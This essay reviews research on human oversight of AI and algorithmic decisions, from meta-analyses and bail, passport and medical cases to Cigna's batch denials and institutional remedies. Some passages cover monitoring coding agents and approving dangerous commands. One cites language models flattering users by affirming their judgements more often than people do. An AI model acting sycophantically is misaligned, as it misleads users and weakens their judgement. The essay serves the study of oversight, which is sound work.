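Access to independent information is the clearest difference between the better results and the worse ones. Child-protection workers had heard the call and could open the family's file, and the clinicians who read knee scans had the patient's history. London police officers checked people's identities in the street and exposed 14 wrong matches that had looked credible in the pictures. The Patriot crew's extra check, in contrast, repeated one the computer had already made.

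Overseers who have information the system lacks also need to know which facts matter, and may have to look for them. Judges have plenty of extra information, yet 90% of those in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others.

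People can learn which facts matter if they find out how their earlier decisions turned out. Passport officers rarely do, which may be why experienced officers were no more accurate than new ones. Judges can get this feedback only about people they release. A judge who learns only from the mistakes she hears about will tend to detain more people, even if this makes her decisions worse.

Lack of time clearly hurt the Patriot crew, and it limits anyone who has to read code as fast as an agent can write it. It explains less in other cases. In the Australian passport study, specialist examiners and ordinary staff both had 18 seconds per list, but the specialists got 69% of the lists right and the ordinary staff got 48%.

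People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This may help explain why Anthropic's testers rejected so few dangerous commands, while people who approved each action in Yan's experiment blocked most of the excessive actions, which were much more frequent. But people do not always detect frequent errors. The AI that classified heart sounds ended up wrong every time, and few participants mentioned that it had become less reliable.

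Authority to disagree is the condition that rules most often secure, but it explains the least about when oversight works. Polish clerks and Virginia's judges both had this authority, yet the clerks changed 0.58% of profiles while the judges rejected 56% of recommendations for diversion. There is no good evidence that the changes improved decisions in either case. Overseers need authority to correct errors, but they can also use it to replace right outputs with wrong ones.

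These explanations are tentative because the eight cases differ in many ways at once, and researchers measured success differently in each. Controlled experiments can partly check them.

### The average result of combining people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much like an overseer who approves each decision.

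The researchers compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
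| The same, on tasks where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, on tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

The last row is the most relevant to oversight. Where the AI alone did better than a person alone, adding a person to the AI made the results worse. Organisations often adopt an AI system because it does the work better than their staff, so rules may often require oversight in the cases where it lowered performance. Bainbridge described this contradiction in 1983. The case for oversight is stronger if an organisation adopted the system because it was cheaper.

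One of the experiments shows how much depends on the person's own skill at the task. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working alone got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. With the AI, they got 69% of the reviews right, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone.

Human involvement therefore raised errors on reviews from the AI's 27 per 100 to 31, but cut errors on birds from 27 to 10. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes about birds. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the break-even ratio of *d* to *f* was about 2.7 for each, but people's ratio exceeded it only for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

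The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (0.19), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero benefit. Most oversight rules concern choices of the first kind, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant.

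*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis that used AI agents to find and analyse experiments, reached much the same conclusion about newer, generative AI systems. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

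Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The research has therefore mostly measured whether generative AI helps people, while an oversight rule depends on whether people improve on the AI. The automated method may also have introduced mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

People can fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, which Toma and Yusupov describe, doctors had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

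These averages cannot predict how well an overseer will perform in a particular workplace. In the 2024 analysis, nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight have used artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An average also gives little weight to rare disasters, so an overseer who slightly lowers accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent one fatal error.

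### Green's case against relying on overseers

The experiments broadly support Green's first criticism of oversight policies, that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Green applies this criticism to each of the three approaches in the 41 policies.

An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. A right to human intervention after the decision helps only people who ask for it, and the reviewer may be no better than anyone else at judging the algorithm's output.

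Policies that emphasise discretion assume that people will override the wrong outputs and accept the right ones. In the experiments Green cites, people typically misjudged when to depart from an algorithm. Algorithmic advice often improved their predictions, but they would have gained more by following it more selectively.

Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight add further conditions, and Green argues that these do not solve the problem either:

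- Permission to override the system does not help people who override it badly, as many judges do.
- Explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, people gave more trust to an algorithm whose explanations had no basis in how it worked. In another, making a model more transparent left people less able to detect its errors.
- Warnings and instructions to check every output have not eliminated automation bias. People may also give more weight to whatever an algorithm measures, as they did with risk scores.

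Green's underlying reason is Bainbridge's contradiction, which is harder to avoid when the overseer does not know how the algorithm reached its answer. Green accepts that better design could help somewhat, but calls how much an open question.

The criticism is persuasive as a default. It is consistent with the heart-sound experiment and most of the judges in the bail study, and it explains why a rule cannot create competent oversight just by giving someone the right to say no. But it does not show that oversight must fail. People greatly reduced the AI's errors when classifying birds, and clinicians reading knee scans rejected two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and less than 1% of its right ones. In both experiments, people were already good at the task. Green's conclusion is strongest for tasks such as predicting an arrest, where most people have little skill to add.

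### What effective oversight would need

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, and specify when oversight can work. They argue that it is effective if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. None of these has to be perfect. An overseer needs only enough knowledge for the task, and what is enough for sorting emails may not be enough for diagnosing cancer.

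They also observe that someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This is uncomfortable for employers, because an overseer who had no way of knowing about an error could not have prevented it and is not responsible for it.

To make the definition practical, Sterz and colleagues list 16 features of the system, the person and the workplace that can help or hinder oversight. Time pressure threatens causal power and epistemic access. A conflict between roles can threaten intentions, as when a human resources manager has to correct unfair rejections but also invite only the best candidates to interview. She then has a reason not to correct an unfair rejection if the candidate looks weaker on paper.

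Sterz and colleagues' definition is only a partial reply to Green, who could accept all of it and still say that overseers usually lack epistemic access. They explain what an organisation would have to provide, but not how often it can do so. The definition is most useful for diagnosing a failure. For example, if a reviewer cannot tell two faces apart, giving her more authority will not help.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, develops these conditions further. (Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers.) It describes three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also relies on the system when it is right,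 well enough that the two together may do better than either alone.

A rule that requires only "effective" oversight leaves this choice open. The results of the two meta-analyses are discouraging for synergy but provide little evidence about handovers. A person can be useful as a backup when a hospital's AI stops working, even if she would not improve its diagnoses on an ordinary day.

Under the framework, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the overseer can detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act and have a feasible option at the time. These conditions help to locate a failure more precisely. The Patriot crew lacked information, whereas the ordinary passport staff had both photographs in front of them but could not interpret them well enough.

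Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects a single report in real time. A developer looks for a decline in accuracy across many scans and retrains the system, and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital and its suppliers meet their legal duties. These layers would help with failures that are invisible in a single case, such as an AI's gradual decline or a recruiter's bias against women. The broader layers overlap with institutional oversight.

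Evidence for the framework is limited so far. The researchers tried out a planning template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they used it to identify a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help expose a flaw in a plan, but the researchers did not test whether overseers then catch more errors. They also doubt that real-time oversight is feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

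### How well the remedies work

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best way to support people depends on the task. It recommends judging support by objective performance and recovery from errors as well as people's confidence or trust.

Training could in principle help with all four assumptions, but its content matters. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at identifying them later. In the flight simulation, however, only warning students that errors exist did not protect them. Green cites other research finding that training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

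Habits formed at work can also undo training. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Training therefore probably needs to be repeated, with new examples of the system's mistakes.

Explanations are meant to help the overseer notice an error and work out a better answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation, though the researchers describe this finding as exploratory. Explanations could have this effect just by persuading people to follow a good AI more often, so the finding is not evidence that they help people catch mistakes.

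Explanations seem more useful when they are easy to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance when people have a reason to look closely and using the explanations is easier than doing the task unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

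**Cognitive forcing** gives the overseer a judgement of her own to compare with the system's, which helps her notice errors. Sterz and colleagues explain that without one, a judge who sees a high risk score may pay more attention to facts that fit it. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which *AI, Take the Wheel* and Green both cite, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit, perhaps because participants lost confidence in their own answers. Cognitive forcing requires the overseer to do the task herself, so it saves little time and would be impractical for someone approving hundreds of an agent's actions.

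**Planted errors** let an organisation measure how well overseers notice mistakes, because it already knows the right answers. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 outputs a day, one of which contains a planted error. After 100 working days, her employer could estimate the share she catches to within about 10 percentage points. Planting only one a day keeps errors rare, which matters because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

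Telling her each evening whether she caught it would also give her some of the feedback that most overseers lack. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can reveal poor detection, but it did not test whether they improve detection. Planted errors also measure only *d*. To estimate *f*, the employer would have to check how often she rejects correct outputs. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and someone must make sure nobody acts on them.

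**Sending only uncertain cases to people** gives overseers more time for each case and makes errors more common among the cases they see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that has, for example, at least a 95% chance of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, restricting people to the set made decisions more accurate, so it may also help them find a better answer. But they cannot choose the right answer if the set omits it.

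The main weakness is that a system can be confident and wrong. Suppose it makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and sends 500 uncertain cases, containing 120 of those errors, to people. Even perfect reviewers would miss the other 80 errors because they would never see them. Reviewers who caught half of the errors and changed a tenth of the right answers to wrong ones would correct 60 errors and introduce 38, leaving 178. That is still far better than having them review every case, which would correct 100 errors and introduce 980. A European bank that used this method for loans would need to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions for the decisions that no person reviewed.

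AI-assisted review can save time, but the evidence that it helps people notice errors is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors when using a detailed display of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The extra confidence could be harmful if it leads people to check less.

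An AI may also do the checking itself. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, and the testers caught few of the ones it missed. This is a good reason to use the classifier, but it suggests that the AI replaced human review rather than improving it.

Of these remedies, only some kinds of training do much to make overseers want to act well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses or checking that it had graded borderline answers fairly.

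Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, contact with colleagues and a chance to contribute meaningfully. The workshops explored people's experiences but did not establish whether a more satisfying job helps overseers catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Even well-trained reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI if their employer judges them by how many cases they clear.

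## What oversight is for if the overseer misses errors

An overseer who seldom catches a system's errors may still be worth having, because accuracy is only one reason to put a person in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might give that person. She might correct the system's outputs, take over if it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it judges, or be accountable for the result. She might also show that something has been done about the risks, slow the system down, keep a job that automation would have removed, or help the public use the system.

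Lawmakers rarely specify which of the nine purposes they want oversight to serve, and until they do, nobody can tell whether a rule has worked. A clerk who approves every output corrects no errors, but still fulfills the rule if its aim was to preserve the clerk's job. Some of the purposes need no skill in judging outputs. For example, requiring a person to approve every high-frequency share trade would slow trading even if that person knew nothing about shares.

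Most arguments about competence concern the five purposes below.

| Purpose | What the overseer adds | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Better answers | Enough skill that most of her overrides are corrections |
| Justice in the single case | Attention to circumstances that a general rule did not foresee | Knowledge of the person, moral judgement and freedom to depart from the rule |
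| Dignity | Respect for the person as more than a set of data | Real attention, and the power to respond to what she hears |
| Legitimacy | Reasons that the person can accept or contest | An understanding of how the system reached its result |
| Answerability | Someone to hold responsible | Power, information, judgement and time |

### Correcting errors and judging the single case

Even a very good reviewer cannot make up for a bad enough system. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraudulent claims. MIDAS flagged people and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody was checking. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action,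 the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

If the reviewed cases were like the others, only seven in every 100 flags were correct. Reviewers would have had to reject at least 87 of the 93 false flags to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44%. That would be far better than almost any overseer did in the experiments described so far, even though nearly half of the people still accused would be innocent.

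Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can serve individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A score places someone in a group and is based on what happened to its other members. More data makes the group smaller, but the method stays the same. On this argument, even a machine that predicted well on average would not have assessed a person's case on its own merits.

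Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of an operation. It may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable for most people but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Developers could add a question about transfusions, but only after somebody had thought of the problem, and other patients will have circumstances that the form doesn't cover.

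One objection is that people generalise too. A caseworker who thinks "I've seen this kind of family before" is also comparing cases, perhaps less carefully than the software. Binns's argument is therefore a reason to want human judgement, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular official will exercise it. Governments that tailored every decision would also lose the consistency they wanted from algorithms.

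This purpose may require more of the overseer than correcting errors does. She has to recognise that a case is unusual, decide what would be fair, and have permission to do it. An overseer who only checks whether the system applied its rules correctly does none of this.

### Whether a powerless reviewer can confer dignity

The idea that a decision by machine alone offends human dignity shaped the French and European rules. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, whereas a machine reduces a person to their "data shadow". In the weaker version, the human matters because of what she does, such as listening to someone's account or letting them contest the result.

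The strong version of the dignity argument seems to require no competence from the overseer. If dignity depends only on who decides, a poor judge of credit risk can respect an applicant as well as a good one. This is a serious point, since people often accept a less accurate human process in order to be heard, and a jury trial's higher error rate does not obviously make it worse than a statistical model.

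But the argument assumes that a person actually decides. Its strong version therefore requires the overseer to pay attention to each case, though not to judge it accurately. An employee who confirms 500 refusals without opening them has not considered any of the applicants, so it's hard to see how she has shown them respect.

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) argue that a powerless human can make matters worse. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that she must bring a paper insurance card instead of a digital one. The driver expects that a good argument might persuade the clerk, because people can usually be persuaded. But the clerk has no authority to make exceptions, so the system is as rigid as a machine and the clerk in effect only relays its decisions.

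Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this skeuomorphic humanity, after the term for design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter click on a phone camera. They think it harms the driver, who wastes effort appealing to someone who cannot help and may feel deceived when she finds out. They think it also harms the public, because people who don't know the process is already automated lose the chance to decide whether they want it to be.

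They accept that a person's presence can be valuable even when that person has no influence on the decision. Many people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a doctor than from a machine. This is acceptable because the patient need not be mistaken about anything. The doctor can say that the AI read the scan, and can still answer questions and stay in the room. The motor vehicle clerk's role is different because the driver mistakenly believes she can change the outcome.

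A reviewer who cannot judge an output may still protect dignity by listening and explaining, as long as nobody presents her as the decision-maker. If she is presented as the decision-maker, she also needs the power to change the decision and some idea of when to change it.

### Huq's right to a good machine decision

Huq considered four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the poor quality of a machine's reasoning about individuals, and harmful effects on society, such as shifts in power. He concluded that none justifies a general right. He also pointed out that people are involved in every machine decision at some stage, since they choose the data and the goal, so the dispute is about when they should be involved.

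Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk of default do default. Huq's right is broader and also protects fair procedure, privacy and equality.

In one of Huq's examples, people did worse than a machine, and in another, a person caught a machine's error. In Flint, Michigan, a machine-learning tool was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and let people choose where to dig. They found defective pipes much less often, which left more families with bad pipes. In the other example, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check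 had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

A right to a good machine decision would have served Flint better than a right to a human one. It is less clear that it would have helped Taylor. A court could order an agency to fix a background check that often mistakes one person for another, but even a reliable check will make some mistakes, and someone has to deal with them.

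A more basic limit of calibration is that it doesn't show which individuals will default. If 1,000 loan applicants each have a 30% risk of default and the bank refuses them all, it turns away about 700 people who would have repaid, even though the score is perfectly calibrated. Binns's complaint that nobody considered them individually still applies. A human reviewer can improve on this only if she has further information that helps her tell which applicants would repay.

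Huq and Binns disagree less than they first seem to. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement, or where there is nothing suitable to predict, for example because there is no good measure of job performance. They still differ over which decisions are predictions. Huq thinks a machine could make the predictive parts of bail and sentencing decisions, but a judge who reduces a 19-year-old's sentence because of his immaturity is not predicting anything.

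### Reasons and legitimacy

People are more willing to accept a decision if somebody gives them reasons for it, and reasons also tell them what to contest. Software often cannot provide satisfactory ones. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people regarded decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. (The origin of the data mattered far more. People minded when the decision relied on information that a third party had collected for other purposes.)

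A reviewer who does not understand a system's output might make a decision seem more legitimate. For example, she can write a fluent letter explaining why the bank refused a loan, but if she worked backwards from the software's score, the letter gives only her guess about how the software reached that score. An applicant who relies on the letter may spend weeks correcting a fact that had no effect on the decision.

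The appearance of human judgement can also make errors harder to find. If a signature reassures people that someone has looked at the file, fewer will complain, so fewer mistakes will be found.

Appearances matter in law. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely appear to be biased, because the public would otherwise lose faith in the courts. But judges must also actually be impartial, whereas a nominal reviewer provides only the appearance of human judgement.

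### The moral crumple zone

The last purpose, having someone answerable, is the easiest to achieve on paper, because an organisation only has to name a person. But that person may have had no way to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects "the integrity of the technological system", as Elish puts it in a passage quoted by Crootof and colleagues. This also protects the people who designed, bought and installed the system.

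In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had chosen to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let the crew transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The ship turned unexpectedly, and the crew believed they had lost the steering.

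The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. According to the investigative journalists whom Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences. (After surveying its crews, the Navy did decide to replace the touchscreen controls with a physical throttle and wheel.)

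The captain played a part, since he chose the manual mode. Elish's idea can still apply when an operator is partly to blame. She warns that an investigation may stop at the nearest person, which would leave the next ship with the same small type. Crootof and colleagues sensibly suggest that a person can fairly be held responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The captain had the power to decide but lacked the information.

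These conditions are nearly the same as those oversight needs to catch errors, so accountability is a poor fallback for a rule that fails to improve accuracy. Blaming an overseer who could not have caught an error will not prevent the next one.

### Cigna's reviewing doctors

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Software checked whether Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

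Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. That is true of the treatment already received, but a patient who has to pay an unexpected bill may well avoid the next test.

The speed does not prove that the denials were wrong. If the software compares codes correctly and the policy excludes the test, a longer look might change little. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement to the decision. It serves as proof that the company took a required step, which Crootof and colleagues call a stand-in role. Arizona's newer rule that a medical director must exercise independent judgement on each medical denial would not allow such a signature.

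Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna had broken the terms of health plans under which a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. The ruling still matters for oversight in general because it treats a promise of human judgement as requiring more than a human signature.

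### Tying fault to real control

The doctors could point to the signature to show that they had followed the company's process, and the insurer could point to it to show that a doctor had decided. Courts need some way to examine what the doctor actually did before signing. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a proposal by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spain and France. She argues that an operator's fault should depend on whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and actually used it.

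Silva Urdaneta sets four conditions for such control. The operator must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real possibility of contradicting it, and have effective power to intervene. Records of what happened help prove that these conditions were met, but they are not themselves control. The list leaves out motives, though asking whether the operator used her capacity partly covers them.

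To win a case, a victim would have to show both that oversight was poor and that it caused the harm. Causation is difficult to prove because even a good overseer misses some errors. One possible solution is the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court compensates someone for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. Suppose properly supported doctors catch 40% of the tumours a system misses, but a hospital gives its doctors no time to look. A patient whose tumour the system missed cannot prove that a better review would have found it, but she can argue that she lost a 40% chance of detection. A hospital's records of how often its overseers catch errors could then affect how much it has to pay.

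Silva Urdaneta would not automatically hold the system's provider or deployer liable instead if the operator lacked control. A court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. She also thinks the AI Act's oversight duties can help define reasonable care, but that breaking them should not by itself create liability.

This is fair to defendants but may be hard on victims, who would have to work out what happened inside two or three companies. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a more direct remedy, which is to shift liability from the people who use an AI product to those who create it. It argues that contracts limiting liability and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its origin already distance developers from the harm their products cause and make victims less likely to recover damages. The shift would put pressure on developers, who can change the design. But a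 developer cannot control whether a hospital gives its doctors five minutes per scan or fifteen seconds, which Silva Urdaneta's approach would take into account.

### Green's second criticism

Green argues that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe. If an agency worries that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, requiring a person to check it relieves the worry without fixing the algorithm. He argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned. The Michigan system, with its 93% error rate, is a good example of one that no reviewer should have been asked to correct.

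The policies also shift blame onto the people who use the algorithms. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its precision and objectivity, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected. This lets an agency credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for bad ones. Green also reports that after Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Detroit, representatives of all three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the police who had used it.

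Part of the second criticism would apply even if overseers were excellent. If a city's cameras track everyone who attends a protest, an officer who corrects every mistaken identity makes the surveillance more accurate. Green thinks good oversight would then make the system harder to oppose, because its critics could no longer point to the errors.

There is less evidence for this criticism than for the first. Green shows that officials and companies cite human oversight when defending their systems, but not that they would have dropped those systems without it. Michigan ran MIDAS without a human reviewer and added people in response to its failure. If oversight rules ended, some governments might automate more, which is why Green does not propose simply removing the human.

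### Controls on the institution

Green proposes a two-stage process for an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would judge trustworthiness by rigorous tests and by whether outsiders can examine the algorithm's code and data.

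If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the decision, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also do so in the two mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

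An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would have to test the people too. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the staff who will do the job. The break-even test belongs at this stage, before the algorithm affects anyone's benefits. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring overrides once the algorithm is in use.

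In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations and responding to comments.

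Johann Laux, who with Ruschemeier criticised the AI Act's treatment of automation bias, would keep human overseers but design oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers, demand public reasons and let courts review decisions so that they don't have to rely on finding trustworthy politicians. Laux applies similar principles to oversight, so overseers might serve limited terms, decide in groups and have to justify what they do.

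Laux also distinguishes overseers whose decision is a necessary part of the process, such as a judge passing sentence, from those who only correct what a system has done, such as an engineer watching a self-driving system. The two types fail differently, so they need different safeguards. As in face matching, a second reviewer adds little to a group decision if they know the first reviewer's answer or share the same blind spot.

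In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the AI Act and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Drawing on studies of expertise in radiology, policing and other fields, she argues that people develop the ability to oversee through their dealings with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. On this view, a radiologist learns to doubt an AI's output partly by arguing about difficult scans with other radiologists.

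AI could erode those relationships. A confident score may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague for advice. Banks cites a study that found leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred models that agreed with them. She also wants professionals and developers to work together on data and monitoring, because people who use a system can often explain why its data are misleading.

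Banks's essay does not test whether better relationships help people catch errors, but some of the earlier evidence fits her account. The Colorado social workers discussed every report in a team, and their choices seem to have improved when they could see a family's score. In London, police officers discovered wrong matches by speaking to the people they had stopped. Neither study isolated the effect of conversation, and people in a group can also persuade each other to make a mistake.

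### Cost, delay and the limits of agencies

Institutional controls are expensive. A national benefits agency could afford Green's experiments and spread the cost over millions of decisions, but a town that wants software to prioritise housing repairs could not. The town might give up a useful tool or copy another town's report, which may not apply to its own staff. Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses, which reduces the problem, but someone must still decide which uses count as high-stakes. Small agencies could also share tests of the same product, although each would still have to check how its own staff use it.

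Delay is also harmful if the existing process is bad. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and a new system with tested overseers would wrongly refuse 6%. In an office that handles 50,000 applications a year, each year spent reviewing the new system means 2,000 more people are wrongly refused a benefit. This is a reason to run small provisional trials and to compare the system with present practice instead of with perfection. The tests are still needed, because without them nobody would know that the new system's figure was 6%.

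Agencies may also do the job badly. The officials who write the justification often want the system, the company selling it may withhold information, and a city council isn't especially good at interpreting error rates. Green admits that getting the public to participate effectively is an unsolved problem. Flint is a difficult example for his proposal because public pressure there ended the use of a tool that worked. A requirement to publish the hit rates of both methods might have changed the argument, but residents had reasons to distrust figures from a government that had already poisoned their water.

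No institution can foresee every case. A council may approve a benefits algorithm after excellent tests and still not know that the system has confused one applicant's records with somebody else's. That applicant needs a person who can hear her explanation and correct the result.
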